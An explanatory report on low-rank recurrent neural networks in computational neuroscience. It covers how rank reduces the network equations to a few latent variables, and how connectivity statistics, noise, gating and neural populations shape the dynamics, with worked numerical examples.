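# Why low-rank recurrent networks are easier to reverse-engineer than full-rank networks

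## Recurrent networks, connectivity rank and what counts as an explanation

A recurrent neural network is a set of units connected in loops, so that each unit's activity depends on what the whole network was doing a moment earlier. Neuroscientists use such networks as models of brain circuits. They train a network on a task that an animal can learn, such as reporting which way a cloud of dots drifts, and then reverse-engineer it, which means trying to work out how it does the task. The strengths of the connections, called weights, form the connectivity matrix J, which has one row and one column per unit. The rank of J is the number of linearly independent columns it has. Most trained networks have full rank, meaning that this number equals the number of units, but in a low-rank network all the columns are combinations of a few.

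Low-rank networks are easier to reverse-engineer because the recurrent part of their activity follows a small set of equations, equal in number to the rank of the connectivity matrix, whose terms can all be computed from the weights. A full-rank matrix generally yields no such short set, so researchers have to search numerically for the important dynamics and then trace them back to the connections.

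### The network equation

The usual model describes each unit by a single number, x_i, the total input current to unit i. In the form that Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, use, a network of N units obeys

```
τ dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij φ(x_j) + I_i(t)
```

The left side is the rate of change of the current, multiplied by a time constant τ that sets how slowly the unit responds. The term −x_i is a leak, which would make the current decay towards zero without the other terms on the right. The function φ turns a unit's current into its firing rate. It is usually the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. (Real neurons have no negative firing rates, so this is one of the model's several simplifications.) J_ij is the weight from unit j to unit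 i, so the sum is the total input to unit i from the network. I_i(t) is the external input, typically a few time-varying signals, each delivered to the units through a fixed vector of input weights. An output unit computes the network's output, called the readout, as a weighted sum of the firing rates.

Computers advance this equation in small steps of length dt:

```
x_i(t + dt) = x_i(t) + (dt/τ) [ −x_i(t) + Σ_j J_ij φ(x_j(t)) + I_i(t) ]
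```

In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues used a time constant τ of 10 milliseconds and a time step dt of 1 millisecond. Each current therefore moves a tenth of the way towards the sum of its recurrent and external inputs at every step. If dt equals τ, the leak cancels the old current and the new current equals that sum, which is the most common form in machine learning.

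The N currents at any moment define a point in an N-dimensional space with one axis per unit. As the currents change during a trial, the point traces a trajectory through the space. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) trained a network of 1,000 units to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three input channels, and could plot its eight memory states and the paths between them in three dimensions. The network's connectivity matrix has a million entries. Most of the difficulty of reverse-engineering lies in getting from those entries to the three-dimensional plot, or from the plot to the entries.

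### Rank, singular values and truncation

The simplest matrix other than zero comes from two vectors, m and n, by the rule J_ij = m_i n_j / N. This is their outer product, divided here by the number of units. With three units, m = (1, 2, −1) and n = (3, 0, 6), it gives

```
       1   0   2
J  =   2   0   4
      −1   0  −2
```

Every column of J is a multiple of m and every row is a multiple of n, so the rank is one. If the three firing rates are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying them by J gives recurrent inputs of 0.7, 1.4 and −0.7, which is 0.7 times m. The factor 0.7 is the sum of the rates weighted by n, divided by three. The middle unit's rate does not affect it because the middle entry of n is zero. Other rates would change the factor, but the recurrent input would still be a multiple of m.

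This report calls n the selection vector, because it determines which activity counts, and m the output vector, because it determines how the result spreads over the units. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* uses nearly the same names. Other papers call the vectors "left" and "right", but they disagree on which is which. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) call m the right vector in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, while Beiran and colleagues call it the left vector.

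A matrix of rank R is a sum of R outer products, each with its own pair of vectors. For a network of 1,000 units, a rank-two connectivity matrix can be described by four vectors, which contain 4,000 numbers in total instead of a million.

Singular value decomposition is the standard way of splitting any matrix, low-rank or not, into rank-one terms:

```
J = s_1 a_1 b_1ᵀ + s_2 a_2 b_2ᵀ + … + s_N a_N b_Nᵀ
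```

Each a and each b is a column vector of length one, and the superscript T turns a column into a row. The a vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the b vectors. The numbers s, called the singular values, are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The 3 × 3 matrix above has singular values 5.48, 0 and 0, so its rank is 1. In a low-rank network, the rescaled a vectors can serve as output vectors, and the b vectors multiplied by their singular values can serve as selection vectors.

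Truncation keeps only the k largest singular values and their vectors. The result is the rank-k matrix closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. But two matrices with nearly equal entries can still drive a network to different states, because the recurrent loop applies any small difference again at every step.

A small change to a matrix can change its exact rank. Changing the zero in the middle of the 3 × 3 matrix to 0.1 raises the rank from one to two, although the new singular value is only about 0.06. Deleting connections at random from a low-rank network also makes it formally full-rank, as Herbert and Ostojic (2022) point out in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*. Full-rank matrices can therefore be very different from one another, and the size of the later singular values matters more than whether they are zero.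 Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained simulated agents to find a reward on a track. In their full-rank networks, the first two singular values were on average 5.2 times the mean of the rest. In the networks of Krause and colleagues, the singular values fell off slowly, with no such gap. Training had changed this profile little, and the profile depended strongly on the rank of the matrix before training, which suggests that much of a trained network's rank is left over from its random starting weights.

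### What reverse-engineering asks for

Training specifies what function a network should perform but not how, which is why Sussillo and Barak call trained networks black boxes. An investigator can nevertheless read every weight and record every unit without error. Even so, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic note that people understand how connectivity, dynamics and computation are related only in very specific cases. Since full access is not enough, it helps to specify what a successful explanation would contain.

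An explanation would describe the dynamics that carry out the task. For a memory task, these might be a set of fixed points, which are states where the activity stays after the input ends, and the routes by which a new input moves the activity from one state to another. Numerical searches for fixed points can often supply this part of the explanation for a network of any rank.

An explanation of a recurrent network would also identify the features of the connectivity that produce its dynamics. A good description of the activity is not enough to identify them, because different connectivity matrices can generate identical trajectories. For example, someone who knows only that the activity settles into one of two states does not know which connections keep it there.

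A good explanation would also correctly predict what happens when someone silences a group of units or changes a set of weights. In *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic criticize statistical methods that extract a few hidden variables from neural recordings on this point. Such methods often describe the data well, but they generally don't predict the effect of a new intervention on the circuit. This requirement is the hardest to meet by accident, because a wrong account of the connections can fit all the undisturbed activity and still fail when a tenth of the units are silenced.

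Hawes and Nolan's agents show how much an account of activity alone can explain. Two patterns of activity followed the agent's position along the track. The agent never stopped when the experimenters held those patterns at values from places far from the reward, and it stopped everywhere when they held them at values from the reward zone. This is good causal evidence that the patterns matter, but a unit's share in them was a poor guide to its importance. Manipulating fewer than 2% of the units, chosen by their effect on behaviour, predictably shifted where the agent stopped. Achieving the same shift took more units when they were chosen by their share in the patterns.

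### Activity can have few dimensions when the connectivity has many

A network whose trajectory fits into three dimensions does not necessarily have low rank, and a low-rank network does not necessarily produce such a trajectory.

Rank describes a network's weights, while the dimensions discussed here describe its activity. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish the number of units, which is the dimension of the whole space, from the embedding and intrinsic dimensions of the activity within it. The embedding dimension is the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture a set share of the activity's variance, often 80%. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to specify where the activity is on its path or surface. Points on a ring have an intrinsic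 dimension of one, since a single angle locates them, but a flat ring has an embedding dimension of two and a warped ring three or more. In mice, recordings from the cells that signal head direction form such a ring, bent through many dimensions.

The rank of a network's connectivity can differ greatly from the dimensionality of its activity, as two artificial cases show. If each of N units connects only to itself, with weight 0.5, the connectivity matrix has full rank. But when one weak signal drives this network from rest, every unit follows the same time course, scaled by its input weight, so the activity stays on a single line. If all the connections are then removed, the rank is zero, but the activity fills all N dimensions when each unit receives its own independent input.

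Trained networks behave more like the single-line case. Krause and colleagues trained networks of 100 units, with no constraint on the weights, to integrate one of two noisy signals depending on context or to produce sine waves of a requested frequency. Fewer than ten dimensions held more than 95% of the variance of the activity throughout training. But when they truncated the weight matrix, an example network for the integration task needed 88 of its 100 singular values to bring its error within four times the original, their fairly lenient criterion for recovered performance. An example network for the sine-wave task needed 86.

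The gap arises because the matrix J acts only on the firing rates that occur. If these stay within a subspace of d dimensions, one could replace J with a matrix of rank d or less that agrees with it on that subspace, and the trajectories would not change. The recordings therefore don't show how J acts on other patterns of activity. If a new input or a perturbation pushes the activity out of the subspace, the replacement may act differently from J, so it is safe only for the conditions that produced it. Truncating J does not find this replacement, because truncation ranks directions by the size of the weights, regardless of where the activity goes.

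Whether low-rank connectivity produces low-dimensional activity depends on the input. Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, find that the activity of a low-rank network stays low-dimensional when the noise is low-dimensional but can become high-dimensional when the noise is high-dimensional. Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, simulated a linear network with weak random connections and one strong rank-one term of strength −10, whose output and selection vectors point along the same direction. They drove every unit with its own slowly varying noise. The activity was about as high-dimensional as the noise, and it varied least along the direction of the rank-one term. At a steady state, the network divides any input along that direction by 1 − (−10) = 11, which cuts the variance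 by a factor of 121. In the simulation, the variance was 132 times smaller than along a random direction. When they made the two vectors perpendicular instead, the same kind of noise produced activity with over 40% of its variance in one direction.

Rank and activity dimension constrain each other in some settings. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2024) derives a relation for one class of large nonlinear networks, in which the dimension of the activity depends only on the variance of the weights and the effective rank of the connectivity, which measures how many rank-one terms dominate. This relation does not make rank and dimension equal.

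### Where the low-rank framework came from

Low-rank terms appeared in several kinds of network before anyone studied them as a class, as Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic recount. John Hopfield's memory network of 1982 stores each item by adding one rank-one term to the matrix, with the stored pattern as both output and selection vector. Echo-state networks (2004) and FORCE learning (2009) start from a large random network and, in their basic versions, train only a readout, whose signal returns to the network as an input. This feedback loop is equivalent to a rank-one term. If the readout is z = (1/N) Σ_j w_j φ(x_j) and it reaches unit i with strength m_i, then unit i receives m_i z, which is the same as adding m_i w_j / N to every weight J_ij. The Neural Engineering Framework, Eliasmith and Anderson's method for designing networks that compute a chosen function, uses the same kind of feedback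 loop. *Structure of activity in multiregion recurrent neural networks* (2024) adds to the list ring attractors, whose stable states form a circle, and autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic developed a single theory of networks whose connectivity is the sum of a low-rank part and a random part. They let the output and selection vectors differ, and showed that the geometry of these vectors and the input vectors predicts the main dimensions of the activity. They then used the theory to choose vectors for networks that perform four tasks, the hardest of which was integrating one of two noisy signals according to context. None of these networks needed a rank above two. The theory assumes that the low-rank part is weak and unrelated to the random part, conditions that echo-state and FORCE training do not guarantee.

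They ended by conjecturing that the low-rank structure inside an arbitrary trained network might determine its low-dimensional dynamics and what it computes, since truncation can approximate any matrix by one of low rank. They offered this as a working hypothesis for reverse-engineering, and left open when the low-rank approximation would compute the same thing as the full network.

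## How low rank reduces thousands of equations to a few

When the connectivity matrix has low rank from the start, the short set of equations follows from algebra alone. The derivation substitutes the vectors that define the matrix into the network equation, discards the activity that dies out, and rewrites the rest in terms of a few coordinates.

### From N currents to R latent variables

Write the connectivity matrix as its sum of R outer products, J_ij = (1/N) Σ_r m_i^(r) n_j^(r), where the superscript r labels the pairs of output and selection vectors. Write the external input as a sum of signals u_s(t), each with its own vector of input weights, the input vector I^(s). The network equation then becomes

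```
τ dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_r m_i^(r) [ (1/N) Σ_j n_j^(r) φ(x_j) ] + Σ_s I_i^(s) u_s(t)
```

For each r, the square bracket is a single weighted average of the firing rates and has the same value for every unit, like the factor 0.7 in the earlier three-unit example. The recurrent and external inputs can therefore change the activity only along the R output vectors and the input vectors.

The activity can be split into a part that lies in the span of those vectors (the set of all their weighted sums) and a remainder outside it. Only the leak acts on the remainder, so it shrinks as e^(−t/τ). After five time constants, or 50 milliseconds if τ is 10 milliseconds, less than 1% of it is left. If the network starts at rest, the remainder is always zero.

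The activity inside the span can be written as

```
x_i(t) = Σ_r κ_r(t) m_i^(r) + Σ_s v_s(t) I_i^(s)
```

The coefficients κ_r are the latent variables of the network, and each v_s is the coordinate along one input vector. Substituting this sum into the network equation and matching the terms that multiply each vector gives

```
τ dκ_r/dt = −κ_r + (1/N) Σ_i n_i^(r) φ( Σ_l m_i^(l) κ_l + Σ_s I_i^(s) v_s )
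τ dv_s/dt = −v_s + u_s(t)
```

The second line contains no recurrent weights, and its solution is a smoothed copy of the input signal. The first line stands for R equations that describe the network's own dynamics. These equations are closed because their right-hand sides contain only the latent variables, the smoothed inputs and fixed weights. Once they are solved, the sum above gives the current of every unit.

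Beiran and colleagues point out that these equations hold for any finite low-rank network, whatever the entries of its vectors. They take the output and input vectors to be perpendicular, so that each κ_r is a simple projection of the activity, but the equations require only that these vectors be linearly independent. The same reduction works for the small time steps of a computer simulation, and Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026) give the corresponding equation in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows*.

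Even a network of three units obeys the reduction exactly. Take the vectors m = (1, 2, −1) and n = (3, 0, 6) from the earlier example, with tanh units and no input. The weighted average of the rates is (1/3)[3 tanh κ + 6 tanh(−κ)], which equals −tanh κ, so the whole network reduces to

```
τ dκ/dt = −κ − tanh κ
```

Both terms pull κ towards zero, so any activity dies away. If the last entry of n changes from 6 to −6, the equation becomes τ dκ/dt = −κ + 3 tanh κ. A small positive κ now grows to about 2.98, where κ = 3 tanh κ, and a small negative κ settles at about −2.98. Changing that one entry reverses the sign of three weights in J and lets the network store a yes or a no. The reason is easier to see in the equation than in the nine weights.

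The same steps are valid for a full-rank matrix, but they do not reduce the number of equations. A full-rank matrix needs N output vectors, which span the entire space, so there is no remainder to discard. The result is N coupled equations for N latent variables, which is the same network written in different coordinates.

### How much is left to understand

Valente and colleagues trained low-rank networks of 512 units. A full-rank network of that size has 262,144 recurrent weights and is described by 512 coupled equations. If the weight matrix is rank-one, two vectors with a total of 1,024 entries determine all the weights, and the recurrent dynamics reduce to a single equation.

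With one latent variable, κ, and constant input, one can plot the right-hand side of the equation as a curve against κ. The fixed points are where the curve crosses zero, and its slope there shows which of them are stable. At rank two, the plot becomes a field of arrows in a plane. The advantage shrinks as the rank grows, because nobody can draw the dynamics of twenty latent variables, and an investigator would have to search them numerically, much as one searches a full-rank network.

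At rank two or more, the individual latent variables also lose some of their meaning, because one can mix the output vectors with each other and make the opposite change to the selection vectors without changing J. Singular value decomposition picks one version by a convention unrelated to what the network computes. Kim and colleagues show that, under their conditions, recordings of activity also determine the latent variables only up to such a linear mixing. It is therefore safer to interpret the space that the output vectors span than any one axis in it.

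The exact equation still sums over all the units, so for 512 units the curve depends on 1,024 entries. A computer can evaluate the sum instantly, but the sum does not show which property of the entries gives the curve its shape. Identifying that property requires an assumption about how the entries are distributed.

### A rank-one network with two stable states

In this example, the entries of m come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one. Each entry of n is twice the matching entry of m plus an independent draw from the same distribution. The overlap σ_nm, the scalar product of the two vectors divided by N, is then 2 apart from sampling error. The network has tanh units and no external input.

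The exact equation contains the average of n_i tanh(m_i κ) over all the units. In a large network the independent part of n contributes nothing to this average, since it is as often positive as negative for any given value of m_i. What remains is twice the average of m_i tanh(m_i κ). A standard identity for Gaussian variables, Stein's lemma, turns this into a product:

```
τ dκ/dt = −κ + σ_nm κ ⟨φ′⟩
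```

Here ⟨φ′⟩ is the gain averaged over the units. A unit's gain is the slope of its input-output function at its input current, which is 1 − tanh²(m_i κ) in this case. The gain is 1 when the unit is silent and approaches 0 when the unit saturates.

The equation describes a feedback loop. Activity of size κ along the output vector gives the selection vector something to read, and the loop returns it multiplied by the overlap and by the average gain. The activity grows if the returned amount exceeds κ and shrinks if it falls short. For an overlap of 2, numerical integration gives these values:

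| κ | Average gain | Returned by the loop | Rate of change (τ dκ/dt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | +0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.61 | 1.21 | +0.21 |
| 1.34 | 0.50 | 1.34 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.36 | 1.46 | −0.54 |

Zero is an unstable fixed point. Near it the gain is almost 1, so the loop returns about twice what it receives and small disturbances grow. Growth stops at κ ≈ 1.34, where saturation has cut the average gain to one half and the loop returns exactly what the leak removes. Since tanh is symmetric, −1.34 is also a stable point. A brief input can push the network towards either state, and the network stays there after the input ends.

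The same equation determines when these two states exist. At a nonzero fixed point, the overlap times the average gain must equal 1. The average gain is 1 when κ is zero and less than 1 otherwise, so the two states exist only if the overlap is greater than 1. If the overlap is 1 or less, all activity decays. Beiran and colleagues checked both regimes in simulated networks of 1,000 units. Activity died out in the networks with the smaller overlap and settled into one of two nonzero states in those with the larger overlap.

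In this example the investigator needs only two numbers from the weights. The overlap determines whether the network has a memory, and the variance of m sets how far κ can grow before the units saturate. The overlap is also the only nonzero eigenvalue of J, because multiplying J by m gives σ_nm times m. At higher rank, the overlaps between every selection vector and every output vector form an R × R table. Its eigenvalues are the nonzero eigenvalues of the full matrix, a fact that Beiran and colleagues use. Someone studying a rank-two network of 512 units can therefore find the nonzero eigenvalues of its weight matrix from four numbers.

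In a large Gaussian network, if each selection vector has an overlap of 2 with its own output vector and the two cross-overlaps are 0.8 and −0.8, the latent variables circle the origin at a radius of 1.34, with a period of about 16 time constants. The self-overlap sets the radius, as in the rank-one case, and the ratio of the cross-overlap to the self-overlap, 0.8/2, sets the speed. If the cross-overlaps are zero, the rotation stops, and every point on the circle is a fixed point.

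The large-network Gaussian formula can mislead in this last case. In a network of finite size, accidental correlations between the vector entries break the symmetry. Beiran and colleagues found that usually only two stable fixed points remained on the circle, and activity elsewhere on it drifted slowly towards them. The exact equations include this drift because they use the actual entries, but the Gaussian formula leaves it out. The error is less serious in the rank-one example. With 512 units, the overlap in any one random draw differs from 2 by about 0.13, which shifts the two stable states slightly but doesn't remove them.

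Raising the rank does not by itself let a network store more memories as stable fixed points. If all the entries come from a single Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the network has at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank. Having more requires a different structure, such as several populations of units whose entries have different statistics.

### Weights that make no difference

In the Gaussian example, the independent part of n dropped out of the equation even though it contributes to every weight in the matrix. A large part of a low-rank network's connectivity can likewise have no effect on its dynamics.

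In a network of linear units, where each firing rate equals the current, the pattern of rates lies in the span of the output and input vectors once the remainder has decayed. Any component of n perpendicular to that span then has a zero dot product with the rates. For a rank-one network of 512 units with a single input vector, the span has two dimensions, so the components of n along the other 510 dimensions have no influence on the activity.

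Valente and colleagues apply this idea to networks with tanh units. They remove from every selection vector the part perpendicular to all the output and input vectors, and they call the matrix that remains the effective connectivity. This is the matrix they compare when they ask whether two networks work in the same way. (Beiran and colleagues use the same phrase for something else, the overlaps multiplied by the average gains.)

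Kim and colleagues object that the step is right for linear units but may not hold for nonlinear ones. The vector of currents is a multiple of m, but the firing rates are tanh(m_i κ). Because tanh shrinks larger entries by a greater factor, the vector of firing rates points partly outside the span of m. A component of n perpendicular to m can still overlap with that part.

A three-unit network shows how much this can matter. Let m be (1, 2, −1) again and let n be (12, −6, 0). The two vectors are perpendicular, so the effective connectivity as Valente and colleagues define it is zero, and a network with no connections has no memory. Yet the exact equation is

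```
τ dκ/dt = −κ + 4 tanh κ − 2 tanh 2κ
```

and besides the stable point at zero, it has stable points at about ±1.78. The supposedly irrelevant part of n does all the work. This is an extreme case, built by hand with a large n and only three units. In a large network whose entries come from one Gaussian distribution, the perpendicular part of n is independent of m and averages out, as in the bistable example, so the simpler definition is accurate.

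Kim and colleagues also state that in a large network, for units that share the same entries on the output and input vectors, only the mean of their n entries affects the dynamics. To test this, they built a rank-two network of 1,000 units with four stable states. They then changed the distribution of n while keeping its mean the same for each value of m, and the new network had the same four states.

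They recommend a different version of the effective connectivity for comparing finite nonlinear networks. It keeps the part of n that the firing rates observed over time can constrain and shrinks the rest to zero. A component of n perpendicular to every pattern of rates that occurs has no effect, whatever the shape of φ. However, this version depends on which trials were recorded, whereas the definition of Valente and colleagues needs only the weights.

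### Networks that behave alike but learn differently

A component of the weights that has no effect on the network's current behaviour can become important when the network continues to train. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) worked out which features of the connectivity affect behaviour and which affect only learning.

They began with a rank-one network of linear units that has one input and one readout. Four vectors define it: the input vector I, the selection vector n, the output vector m and the vector w of readout weights. With time measured in units of τ, the reduction gives

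```
dv/dt  =  −v + u(t)
dκ/dt  =  −κ + σ_nm κ + σ_nI v
output =  σ_wI v + σ_wm κ
```

Four overlaps determine the output for every input signal. Two measure how strongly the selection vector overlaps with the network's recurrent activity and with the input. The other two measure the same for the readout.

Four vectors have ten overlaps, counting each vector's overlap with itself, which measures its squared length. The six that do not appear in the equations are the four squared lengths, the overlap between the input and output vectors, and the overlap between the readout and selection vectors. Ger and Barak call these six loss-invisible because they cannot change the loss, the error that training tries to reduce.

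The overlaps that don't affect the network's present output still affect how it trains. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In this network, the step for n is a combination of m and I, so the change in σ_nm depends on two of these overlaps: the length of m and the overlap between m and I. Ger and Barak wrote out the equations for all ten overlaps and found that they form a closed system. Two networks that start with the same ten values therefore have identical learning curves, even if their individual weights differ.

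They then built two networks with the same four visible overlaps but different invisible ones. The networks had identical hidden dynamics and outputs, and adding noise to the input did not reveal a difference. They next trained both networks to reproduce a smoothed version of a random signal. The outputs diverged, and one network's error plateaued for a time while the other's did not. The ten-variable theory predicted both curves.

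With nonlinear units, the lengths of the input and output vectors and the overlap between them now affect the output, because they determine how far the currents spread across the units, and the average gain depends on this spread. The length of n, the length of w and the overlap between n and w still don't affect the output. This fits the bistable example, where the extra random part made n longer without moving the stable states. The nonlinear theory assumes a large network with Gaussian entries. Ger and Barak found that training preserved the Gaussian shape well when the learning rate was small, and less well with larger rates or with Adam, a variant of gradient descent.

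Invisible overlaps can also hold information about past training. In the nonlinear case, Ger and Barak trained one network in each of ten identical pairs to store the sign of the last pulse and the other to add up a stimulus. They then trained all the networks on a common third task. A simple classifier could identify a network's first task from the invisible overlaps. It could also do so from the visible ones, but only until the experimenters added a little noise to the values. They ran this experiment on the ten-variable equations rather than on full networks, so it shows what the theory implies but doesn't establish that large trained networks behave the same way.

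In linear networks the traces are less reliable. When a network was trained on one task, then another, then the first again, all ten overlaps returned to their earlier values, because ordinary gradient descent conserves a certain combination of the weights. Adding random errors to the training targets broke this conservation and let the invisible overlaps drift.

These results show that the reduced equation, even when exact, fully explains only what a network does with its present weights. Predicting the effect of further training requires more of the overlaps among the same vectors, and the number of overlaps grows quickly with rank. A rank-three network with one input and one readout has eight vectors and 36 overlaps, including each vector's overlap with itself. The theory also assumes that training adjusts the vectors, whereas many researchers train every entry of J separately.

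### Noise and gates

The derivation requires that every input reach the network through a few fixed vectors and that the leak shrink all the currents at the same rate. Private noise, an independent random signal to each unit, violates the first requirement because it enters through N vectors that span the entire space. The remainder no longer decays to zero because the noise keeps renewing it.

Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues calculated how linear networks of rank one respond to noise. When all the units receive one noise signal through a single input vector, the activity stays in the plane of that vector and m. If the input vector has no overlap with n, the network behaves as though it had no recurrent connections. When each unit receives its own independent noise, the activity has the same variance in every direction except two in the plane of m and n, one with more variance and one with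 less. The recurrent connections then affect two dimensions of the activity per rank instead of one.

*Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network* (2021) shows how to convert a linear low-rank network into a latent linear dynamical system, a model in which a few hidden variables evolve by linear rules and generate the recorded activity. The conversion may need up to twice as many hidden variables as the rank, the same number as above, because the next change in the activity along m depends on the current noise along n, so the model has to keep track of both.

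The low-dimensional computation can survive high-dimensional noise. In a large tanh network with Gaussian entries, each unit's private noise mostly cancels in the weighted average that drives κ. The noise mainly reduces the units' gain by pushing them towards saturation. If it gives each current a standard deviation of 0.5, the average gain at κ = 0 drops from 1 to 0.83, and the overlap needed for two stable states rises from 1 to about 1.21. An investigator could still explain the memory with one equation, although a recording of the units would look high-dimensional. A random full-rank part in the connectivity is a harder case because its contribution depends on the network's own activity. Beiran and colleagues note that it prevents one from writing the dynamics directly as a small closed system.

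Gates break the requirement that all units leak at the same rate. In a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which is widely used in machine learning, each unit has its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the unit's old value at each step. Suppose the activity of three units is (1, 2, −1), which lies along m, and their gates are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The remaining activity is (0.9, 0.2, −0.5), which is not a multiple of m. The gates change with every input, so each step can turn the activity in a new direction, and a low-rank weight matrix no longer confines it to a few dimensions. Giving the units different fixed time constants has a similar effect.

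Gating is compatible with the reduction if a gate acts on a whole rank-one term. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, designed such a network, taking their inspiration from dopamine and other chemicals that alter the strength of many synapses together. A small second network produces a few slowly varying signals s_r(t) between 0 and 1, and each signal multiplies one outer product in the connectivity of the main network. The leak is unchanged, so the activity stays in the same span, and the equation for each latent variable gains a single factor:

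```
τ dκ_r/dt = −κ_r + s_r(t) (1/N) Σ_i n_i^(r) φ(x_i)
```

This factor can act partly like an LSTM's gate. In a linear network whose selection vectors equal its output vectors, with zero overlap between different pairs and a self-overlap of 1 for each, the latent variable decays at the rate (1 − s_r)/τ. When s_r is 0.99, a memory lasts a hundred times as long as it would with the leak alone, and when s_r is 0, it decays at the leak's rate.

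Because the equation is so short, one can also solve it for the gate signal s(t) that produces a given latent variable κ(t). For a rank-one linear network without external input, the solution is s(t) = (1/σ_nm)(1 + τ κ′/κ), where κ′ is the rate of change of κ. Costacurta and colleagues derived the equivalent formula for the network's output and tested it on a timing task, in which the network measures the interval between two cues and then produces a ramp of the same duration. During the ramp, a trained network's gate signal closely matched the prediction, including for intervals not used in training.

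They also trained rank-three versions with 100 units in the main network and five in the small one. Apart from the smoothed inputs, eight variables describe each system: three latent variables and the five units that control the gates. Across ten networks of each kind, the gated networks made smaller errors than ordinary low-rank networks with a matched number of parameters, on both familiar and new intervals. When they held the third gate near its initial value, the network could no longer adjust the slope of its ramp. This links that ability to one rank-one term of the connectivity.

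## Reading a computation from the connectivity of a low-rank network

Beiran and colleagues group units whose connections share the same statistics, which shortens the sum over all the units in the latent equations. The result is a small circuit of interacting latent variables, with coupling strengths determined by the weights.

### Sorting the units into populations

Each unit has one entry in every output vector, selection vector and input vector. In a rank-one network with two signals and two context cues, each unit therefore has six numbers, one from the output vector m, one from the selection vector n and four from the input vectors. With these numbers as coordinates, the network can be plotted as a cloud of N points in six-dimensional space, one for each unit.

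A population is a cluster in this cloud. Beiran and colleagues describe each cluster by the fraction α_p of units that belong to it and by a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which has a mean for every axis and a covariance for every pair of axes. To design a network, they choose these statistics and draw the entries at random. To study a trained network, researchers instead fit a mixture of Gaussians to the entries that training produced.

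The clusters may be hard to see because two populations can both be centred at zero and differ only in the direction in which each cloud stretches. Units with a large positive entry on m tend to have a large positive entry on n in one population and a large negative entry on n in the other. A unit near the centre could belong to either, so the population label describes the group's statistics better than it describes any single unit.

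### The circuit of latent variables

If all the entries have mean zero, Stein's lemma applies within each population just as it did in the bistable network of the single-population example. Adding up the populations gives

```
τ dκ_r/dt = −κ_r + Σ_l C(n_r, m_l) κ_l + Σ_s C(n_r, I_s) v_s

C(x, y)   = Σ_p α_p σ_p(x, y) ⟨φ′⟩_p
```

Here σ_p(x, y) is the overlap of x and y computed over the units of population p, and ⟨φ′⟩_p is the average gain of those units. The effective coupling C is therefore an average of the populations' overlaps, each weighted by the population's size and current gain. Beiran and colleagues write the equation for one constant input, and further inputs add terms of the same form.

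The equation looks linear, but the couplings change as the network runs because the gains do. A population's average gain falls as the input currents spread more widely across its units. The variance of those currents is

```
Δ_p = Σ_r var_p(m_r) κ_r² + Σ_s var_p(I_s) v_s²
```

where var_p is the variance of a vector's entries within population p.

An input vector can thus affect the circuit in two ways. Its overlap with a selection vector drives the corresponding latent variable, and its variance within a population lowers that population's gain, which weakens every coupling that runs through those units. An input that overlaps with no selection vector has only the second effect, so it can change how the network responds to other inputs without directly driving any latent variable.

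If a population's entries have nonzero means, the equation gains another term, equal to the population's mean entry on n_r times its mean firing rate. This term acts like an extra input to κ_r whose size depends on the current state. As in the single-population case, the description is exact only in the limit of very large networks.

For the rank-one network with two signals and two cues, the zero-mean circuit has ten numbers per population, five overlaps with n and five variances. Two populations and their relative size bring the total to 21 numbers, compared with 3,072 vector entries in a network of 512 units.

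### Choosing between two signals

In context-dependent decision-making, a subject receives two noisy signals at once, such as the motion and colour of a cloud of dots. A cue indicates which signal to add up over time and which to ignore. The network's weights stay the same from trial to trial, so the cue has to change their effect on its activity.

One latent variable and two populations of equal size are enough. In population 1, the selection vector has an overlap of 2 with signal A and none with signal B. Population 2 has an overlap of 2 with signal B and none with A. In both populations, n also has an overlap of 2 with m. When the cue for A is on, the average gain is 0.9 in population 1 and 0.1 in population 2, so the couplings are

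```
signal A to κ:  ½ × 2 × 0.9 + ½ × 0 × 0.1 = 0.9
signal B to κ:  ½ × 0 × 0.9 + ½ × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1
κ to itself:    ½ × 2 × 0.9 + ½ × 2 × 0.1 = 1.0
```

The coupling of κ to itself exactly cancels the leak, which leaves τ dκ/dt = 0.9 v_A + 0.1 v_B. The network adds up both signals but gives A nine times the weight of B. The cue for B swaps the gains to 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B and leaves the self-coupling at 1, so the network now accumulates mainly B.

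The cue can produce these gains through the variance of its input weights alone. For tanh units, currents with a standard deviation of 0.35 give an average gain of 0.9, and a standard deviation of about 8 gives 0.1. The input vector of the cue for A therefore needs small entries on population 1 and large entries of both signs on population 2. The large entries saturate the units in population 2, which then barely respond to other inputs.

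The couplings stay at these values only while κ and the signals are small. If the entries of m have variance one, a κ of 0.5 reduces the gain of population 1 from 0.9 to 0.77 and the self-coupling from 1 to 0.87. The integrator then leaks, with a time constant of about eight times τ. A smaller variance of m would extend the range over which it integrates well, provided n keeps the same overlap with m.

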